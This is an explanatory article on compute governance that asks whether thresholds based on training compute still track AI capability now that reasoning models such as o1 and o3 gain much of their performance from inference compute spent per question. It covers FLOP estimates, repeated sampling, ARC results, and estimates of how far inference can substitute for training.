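# Inference-time reasoning compute and the governance focus on training runs

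## Why did AI governance concentrate on large training runs?

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, it runs on. Building an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count them, restrict their sale and ask their owners how they use them. From about 2018, the researchers who developed this idea concentrated on the use of chips to train new models. By 2024, the United States and the European Union both had rules that imposed extra duties above certain amounts of training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. o1 and its successor o3 owed much of their performance to compute used on each question after training had ended, which a rule based only on training compute does not count.

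### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large model has many billions of them. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. It calculates which token probably comes next based on the tokens so far, and it generates an answer by repeating that calculation for every token.

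In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) divides the making and use of a model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. In deployment, customers and the developer's own staff use the finished model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Most of it happens in deployment, though some also happens during post-training.

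Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives an example of how the two are related. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

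Two rules of thumb, which go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), turn the size of a model into an amount of compute:

- Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute in FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The factor of 2 arises because, in a single forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because it has to compute corrections for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, explains. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter.

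Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would occupy about 33,000 A100s for a week at their rated speed, and longer in practice, since real clusters run well below it. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is about half a second on one A100 at the rated speed. The developer could serve 45 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. If the model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the number would fall to 450 million.

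The word "active" matters for models with a mixture-of-experts design, which send each token through only part of the network. A model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion of them per token needs 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, a tenth of what its full size suggests. The second rule also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the preceding text, which grows with the length of that text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this compute as minor for texts shorter than about twelve times the model's internal width, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. Few people had reason to worry about that limit in 2020, but long chains of reasoning can reach it, and the rule then understates the compute needed for an answer.

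### The case for watching training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) credits Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to point out how much compute matters for governing AI. The way AI was developing in those years made the idea persuasive. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010 and grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from developers spending more. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that simple methods with more compute had repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in by hand.

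*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* quantified this a year later. It measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and training compute grew. It followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about the same proportion.

If ability rises with training compute, new and dangerous abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Regulators could then use compute to identify frontier models and leave the rest of the industry alone. Ord describes the assumption this way in retrospect, and adds that many people had come to assume that training runs would keep growing every year.

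Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities set out the practical side of the argument most fully. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and the capacity one user takes up is unavailable to others. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Whoever holds the chips can deny a user access. Chips have measurable speeds, so an inspector can quantify a data centre's capacity, which nobody can do for talent. The supply chain is also narrow, since TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

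Most industries face rules on the sale and use of their products, but Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons for AI oversight to begin with training. First, one copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so once someone has published, leaked or stolen the weights, no regulator can reliably find every copy. Second, the harm a model does may not be proportional to how much it is used. A single user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can pass it on to anyone, and a model that its developer runs only in-house could still reach private code or its own weights. They also expected rules on deployment, but thought these would be inadequate against the worst risks without rules on development. Their first reason assumes that a little hardware is enough to bring out a model's full ability, an assumption that is weaker for a model that needs a large amount of inference compute per task.

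Heim and Koessler identified six features that make training compute a useful regulatory trigger. It tracks risk and is easy to measure. Developers find it hard to circumvent, because a smaller training run with the same methods yields a weaker model. They can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to secure the weights against theft. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and for one of 10²⁶ at about $70 million. These estimates assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100 hour, which the two called optimistic, and exclude staff and all experiments before the final run. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set its threshold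 at 10²⁶.

### Claims about capability, claims about practicality

Some reasons for focusing on large training runs are claims about what makes a model capable, and others are claims about what a regulator can see, count and police with the resources it has. Using more inference compute affects the two kinds differently.

| Claim | Kind | Effect of heavy inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute predicts what a model can do | Capability | Weakens it: equal training compute no longer implies similar performance |
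| A developer cannot reduce training compute without losing ability | Capability | Weakens it: inference offers a second way to buy ability |
| Developers know the figure before release | Practicality | Leaves the figure as knowable as before, but it covers less of what determines performance |
| Large runs need rare chips in a few places | Practicality | Leaves it true of training; inference can spread over many sites |
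| Only a few firms can pay for such runs | Practicality | Leaves it unchanged for training; others can buy inference task by task |

Counting training compute therefore keeps most of its practical advantages. A regulator can still measure a training run in advance and verify the figure with the cloud provider. But it has become doubtful how much the regulator can infer from that figure about the finished system, and without that link, being easy to measure is of little use.

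Growing training budgets also cast doubt on the claim about few firms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected, as its median estimate, that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. One firm can train several models, so these are not counts of firms. But a fixed threshold that covered only a handful of models in 2024 will cover many more as training budgets grow, regardless of what happens to inference.

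### What the proponents had already said about inference

Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. They cited estimates of 90 per cent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business and 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia. Google had put inference at 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Such figures include search, translation and voice recognition for billions of people. Sastry and colleagues read them mainly as a sign of how widely AI systems were used, and so of how large an effect they might have. They did not treat total inference as a measure of any one system's capability.

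Their paper mentions the other possibility in a footnote. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, generate many candidate answers and choose among them, so that more tokens from a small model can match fewer tokens from a large one. In another footnote, they concede that compute governance will have less control over small deployments, especially where the weights are freely available, though it could still help to show which actors hold the largest inference capacity. Their argument did not depend on these qualifications at the time.

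Heim and Koessler addressed the question more directly because they had to decide what a threshold should count. They knew of estimates that enhancements after pre-training, including fine-tuning and prompting methods, could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws described pre-training, so there was no evidence to support a combined figure. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), so including it would hardly change the total. Other developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would make re-measurement a constant burden.

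They proposed allowing for these gains when setting the threshold. They said regulators should judge a model by what the enhanced system can do, and could add a safety margin of "an order of magnitude or so" for future techniques. A margin of exactly ten would cover half of the range they cited. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵.

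The margin also depended on Heim and Koessler's forecast that post-training enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, though they granted that pre-training "might become less crucial". The current version of their paper dates from August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The argument that little compute is used outside pre-training has held up worst. According to reports that Ord cites, xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training it.

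Other supporters of thresholds were also considering compute use outside training by the end of 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, has a section on whether such use affects performance and risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, treats inference as one of several loopholes, alongside distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

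### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against compute thresholds before reasoning models arrived. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She attributed the gains to better data, distillation and improved training methods. But she compared parameters, while the laws are based on operations, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it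 seems. By the first rule of thumb, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than one with 180 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens (5.4 × 10²³). Still, models of similar size have improved, and Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability.

Hooker's second criticism was that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict the scale at which it could help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, which is what policymakers need to know. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and many of the fitted curves are based on fewer than a hundred models. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

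Hooker also pointed to compute outside training. She listed techniques that raise performance while adding little or nothing to the training total: sampling many answers and keeping the best, having the model reason step by step, letting it look things up, or giving it whole books to read with the question. She noted that someone who supplies sensitive biological data at the moment of use can make the training figure irrelevant. She relied on the same estimate of 5- to 20-fold gains as Heim and Koessler, but took it as a reason to distrust the measure rather than to add a safety margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats this part of her critique in a discussion of how compute thresholds erode.

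Hooker proposed changing the triggers rather than abolishing them. Each year, scrutiny would fall on the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index that combined compute with other measures, and laws would define much more exactly which operations count. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from her employer, Cohere, presented similar options to legislators.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant problems but misjudged what thresholds are for. They conceded most of the facts. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore wanted to use it only as a first filter. Developers whose models crossed the threshold would have to notify the authorities and test the models, and the test results would then determine which safeguards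 were needed. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, added that without some filter every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests on every new model, and that many of the rival measures, such as the number of users, become available only after release.

The reply works well for false positives. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only the money spent on tests. But nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model below the threshold, so the second stage never begins. Hooker had warned of such false negatives, and inference compute adds to them by making models that stay under the threshold more capable. Transformer discussed the problem with o1 in mind and suggested that regulators could also count reinforcement learning or even inference compute, or extend the duty to test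 to any model with abilities similar to those above the threshold. It admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

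## What did o1 and o3 change about how compute produces capability?

Until late 2024, most people ran a language model once per question and took its first answer. Developers who wanted better answers trained better models. Most of the techniques for using more compute on each question are older than o1, but they had helped mainly where a computer could check the answer.

### Ways to spend compute on a question

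The simplest technique is to let the model write more before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, which may be too little for a problem with many dependent steps. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, so it can build on it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that generating one token takes about 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far) FLOP, so each token takes more compute as the chain grows. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the 100,000th token takes almost three times as much compute as the first. A chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁶ under the rule of two operations per parameter for each token. Ten separate chains of 10,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

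The second technique uses separate chains. The model attempts the same question many times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A vote, a test or another model then picks one of the answers. The attempts can run at the same time on different chips, so the user does not have to wait longer.

Search works on partial answers. The system proposes several next steps, scores them, drops the poor ones and continues from the rest. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries, but a system that could reliably check each step would need only about twenty attempts at individual steps. Reliable checks on half-finished work are rare, though, and learned scoring models make mistakes. A related method revises a complete answer in response to feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the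 report on a competition in solving abstract puzzles, emphasises these refinement loops. The best entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a compute cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

In a long agent run, the model might open a file, change some code, run it, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the software around the model either drops the oldest text or has the model replace it with a summary, called compaction. Ord suspects that once a run needs compaction, performance rises more slowly with further compute. He puts the window of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at one million tokens, and thinks that beyond that point many agents in parallel may become competitive with a single long run.

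Developers combine these techniques. For example, Brown and colleagues had a model attempt each software repair problem 250 times, and each attempt was a complete agent run.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
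|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and a test contains easy and hard ones. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each, about 30 per cent with five and 56 per cent with 250. If every fault had had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58 per cent and 250 practically all. The actual results were lower because the model almost never succeeds on many of the faults. Repeated attempts don't help when p is zero. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the problems in a programming test in 10,000 attempts at each.

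Brown and colleagues define coverage as the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. To use a correct attempt, a person or a program has to identify it. Picking an attempt at random succeeds no more often than making a single attempt, however many there are to pick from. For software, the researchers could run the tests that came with each program, and for formal proofs they used a proof checker. For ordinary maths problems, they tried majority voting and a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of maths problems rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate with any of these selection methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

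Voting stops helping because it favours whichever answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and makes one particular mistake 30 per cent of the time, more votes make the mistake more likely to win. With an imperfect automatic test, more attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass. If one attempt in a thousand is wrong but passes the test, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. Tests can also reject correct work. In the programming set, 35 of 122 problems had reference solutions that failed their own tests.

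OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports how much selecting among solutions improved the model's results. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 solutions per problem. The system generated many more than 50, chose among them using test cases and a learned score, and earned 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model earned 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's own judging then checked the solutions.

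### What reinforcement learning added

Earlier models could reason step by step when asked, but they gained much less from extra compute. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o averaged 9.3 per cent with one attempt per problem and 13.4 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts.

Longer reasoning helps little if errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it finishes with none uncorrected 90 per cent of the time. Pre-training gives a model few examples of such correction, since people mostly publish finished arguments without the failed attempts.

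During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem with a known answer many times. The training software checks the results and adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to write out the reasoning in advance. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to recognise and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. A single chain of reasoning can then include some of the searching and checking that earlier systems needed separate software for.

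The training works best where a computer can check the answer, and the gains followed that pattern. People who compared answers preferred o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and maths, but they did not prefer it for some writing tasks. Taking a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score on AIME from 74.4 to 83.3 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same vote raised its score only from 77.3 to 78.0 per cent, and its score on the biology questions fell slightly.

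### The results of 2024

When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used to answer in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each covers about a 100-fold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with more inference and from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains that the training axis leaves out pre-training, because including it would have required OpenAI to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training.

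Three months later, OpenAI let the ARC Prize organisation test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen.

| Setting | Score | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
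|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 6 | 335,000 | $26 |
| High compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 |

o3's high setting used about 172 times as much compute as its low one. Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the increase came from more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra compute raised the score by about 12 points, which halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed.

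The dollar figures are less reliable than the ratio. ARC Prize has recalculated them more than once as OpenAI published prices, most recently using the price of a later product, o3-pro. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original price for the low setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

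ARC Prize considered the result a breakthrough that no amount of compute could have produced with GPT-4, and noted that GPT-4o had scored only 5 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the older models had not been given as much compute as o3. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which repeated sampling alone steadily raised scores on ARC puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the tested o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. ARC Prize could only guess how o3 worked, and supposed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning with the help of an evaluating model. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested.

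### What a logarithmic cost axis hides

A score might rise in a straight line from 20 to 80 per cent on a logarithmic axis as compute grows a hundredfold. If 20 per cent costs $1 per task, then 50 per cent costs $10 and 80 per cent costs $100. The two halves of the line look the same, but the first takes $9 of extra spending per task and the second $90. On an ordinary axis, the curve would rise steeply and then almost flatten.

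In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that brute force typically requires multiplying the compute for each equal gain. Brown and colleagues used brute force, and their coverage curves look much like OpenAI's curve for o1. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the charts could not confirm it. They also could not show how much better o3 was than o1, because nobody had published results for the two at the same cost. The low setting of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low setting of o1, and the high setting of o3 used more than a thousand times as much.

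A better model can shift the curve to the left, so that each score costs, say, a third as much. It can also make the curve steeper or raise the level at which it flattens out. Ord considered the last two more impressive, because cutting the cost to a third is soon outweighed if the next gain multiplies it by ten. Training has the same problem, since scaling laws also require multiplying compute for each equal gain, but a developer pays for training only once and pays for inference every time someone asks a question.

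### Scores and costs in 2026

By 2026, evaluators routinely published costs next to scores. In July, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points on its index of general ability, at $1.04 per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point more at about three times the cost. Terra and Luna, two other models in OpenAI's series, scored 55 and 51 at about half and a fifth of Sol's cost. These are different models at their highest reasoning settings, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and inference, but the last few points clearly added the most cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which connects results for the same model at different reasoning levels, describes the typical pattern as a curve that levels off as thinking time grows.

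More spending does not always produce a better result, though. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments, and its scoring reflects both whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, it scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817 at a lower effort setting.

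The second harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, so Astra did not have to repeat earlier work. Where both harnesses led to a solution, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the second. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens once OpenAI turned on compaction. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none". It still used inference compute, because it produced tokens for each action over a long run, but the result shows that the reasoning setting is a poor guide to a system's capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on many levels.

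### How much of the progress comes from inference?

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and writes much more. Ord tried to separate the effects of these two changes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He used Epoch AI's test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, and for the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Sonnet 3.7 was built from.

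He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. He used the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers as short as the older model's. The gap between that estimate and the older model's actual score was the gain from reinforcement learning at an equal token budget. He attributed the rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer reasoning.

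| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains on the MATH problems were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to argue that training and inference contributed equally to the improvement. To measure what training alone had achieved, they used the reasoning model with its thinking mode switched off, which still beat the older model. But they noted that it also wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of its advantage came from inference too.

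The shares of the gain that Ord assigns to training and to inference depend on the order in which he counts them. He first counts the effect of training at a fixed reasoning length, then the effect of lengthening the reasoning. In the reverse order, the older model would first get 30 times as many tokens and then the training. If it could do little with those tokens, nearly all of the gain would be attributed to training. GPT-4o improved little with voting, which suggests that this is at least possible, although voting is not the same as thinking for longer. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning is what makes the long chains of reasoning useful. His order fits the question he cares about, which is how much of the improvement a user loses by refusing to pay for those long chains. It does not show that a model without that training could have made the same gains through inference alone.

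Ord's evidence is also limited to one pair of models from one company, tested on maths and science. His straight trend line for the mock AIME can't be exactly right, because scores can't go below zero or above 100, though he found that inference still dominated with a curved line. He could not repeat the analysis for successive generations of reasoning models, because outsiders cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else that changed between two releases.

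For those later generations, he used OpenAI's charts, which showed accuracy rising half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. He concluded that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. On this view, more reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive for developers, and most further gains would raise the price of every use.

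Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted a good part of this. It agreed that where a model can solve a task at all with more inference, buying inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning, and that training opens up new tasks largely by letting the model make use of longer outputs. It disagreed mainly about how long the high costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Overall, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times per year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

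Part of the saving comes from cheaper chips and more efficient software, and part from distillation. Developers have also trained models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Epoch AI noted that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the measured fall may overstate the real one. It also distrusted the factor of 10,000, which depends on a few points on a chart without numbers. Better training methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method gave more than twice the slope of a common older one.

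This reply doesn't refute Ord's decomposition as an account of what a new model costs on the day of its release, but it is a much stronger answer to the idea that advanced abilities will stay expensive. The token savings also support the critics who say that models are getting better at equal budgets. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) likewise claims that Sol beat earlier models with fewer tokens. However, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

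In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) objected to how people measure inference scaling. He observed that a task that takes a person ten hours naturally needs more tokens than one that takes an hour. If running a model costs $10 on a task worth $100 of human work and $100 on a task worth $1,000, the cost has risen tenfold, but the ratio of model cost to human cost hasn't changed. He would speak of inference scaling only when that ratio rises. He suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from models completing larger tasks at a similar ratio, but he illustrated this with invented data.

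Ord replied with cost curves based on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. The curves showed that newer OpenAI models cost less than older ones for some task lengths and more for others. Greenblatt answered that the curves came from cutting agents off partway through a run. He argued that an agent told it had a small budget would work differently and probably do better, so the curves understate what a model can do cheaply, and Ord conceded this.

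Ord has since given a more moderate forecast. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected the contribution of growing compute to AI progress to fall by about half, with an appreciable slowdown starting in 2027 rather than 2026. He also warned that a test that ignores cost might show no slowdown, since developers can keep raising scores for a while by spending more on each task.

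## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of ten below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If heavy inference lets it answer as well as a model trained above the threshold, the threshold covers only one of two equally capable systems. How much training compute inference can replace depends on the exchange rate, which is the amount of inference compute that makes up for a given cut in training compute, and on the plateau, the point at which more inference stops improving the results.

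### Curves of equal capability

Suppose a researcher picks a level of performance, such as 70 per cent on a science test, and plots every combination of training and inference compute that reaches it. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per question on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the points form a curve of equal capability. The middle of the curve slopes downwards because a model with less training compute can reach the same score with more inference compute. The slope gives the exchange rate between the two. If a model with a tenth of the training compute needs a hundred times the inference compute, the rate is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute.

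The curve is roughly L-shaped because inference compute can replace training compute only over a limited range. The curve becomes almost vertical on the left, where a model has too little training to solve some of the problems however often it tries. It becomes almost horizontal on the right, because even a very well trained model needs some inference compute to produce an answer.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, derived the horizontal arm from a scaling law. The law gives a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

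L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. By the rules of thumb, inference compute per token is I = 2N and training compute is T = 6ND. It follows that N = I/2 and D = T/(3I), which gives

L = E + A(I/2)⁻ᵃ + B(T/(3I))⁻ᵇ

With I fixed, more training shrinks only the last term, so the loss cannot fall below E + A(I/2)⁻ᵃ. Each level of loss therefore needs a minimum amount of inference compute per token. Above that minimum, a developer can reduce inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude by training a smaller model for longer, which takes 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. Changing the model's size cannot reduce training compute in exchange for more inference, because developers of the time already chose the size that needed the least training compute. To replace training with inference, they have to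 use the finished model more heavily, with search, repeated attempts or longer reasoning.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

To study search, Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how many positions each one examined before a move. Among weak players, about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search made up for one order less training. The rate was much better among strong players, where 1.1 orders more search made up for 1.6 orders less training. But the range over which search could replace training shrank to nothing as play approached perfection, because perfect play required both.

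For repeated attempts, Villalobos and Atkinson used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each contest problem. When the system could submit only ten candidates, 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, and after that more candidates stopped helping. When it could submit all of them, the fitted curve implied that six orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace about three of training compute. They had low confidence in this larger figure because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data, and because extra attempts had stopped helping on an easier set of maths problems even with unlimited submissions.

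Based on these cases, they expected that in most language tasks, one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute would replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. In tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute would replace about two of training compute. Five to six would replace three to four only where a computer can easily check solutions and failed attempts have little downside, conditions they had seen in programming and formal proofs. They did not expect any combination of similar techniques to replace more than three to four orders of magnitude of training compute.

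The study predates o1 by more than a year. It doesn't measure chain-of-thought reasoning, because there was too little data, and its ranges start from models like GPT-4 that answered more or less directly. A reasoning model at its ordinary settings has already used part of that range, so one can't simply add another two or three orders of magnitude to what o3 did with 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

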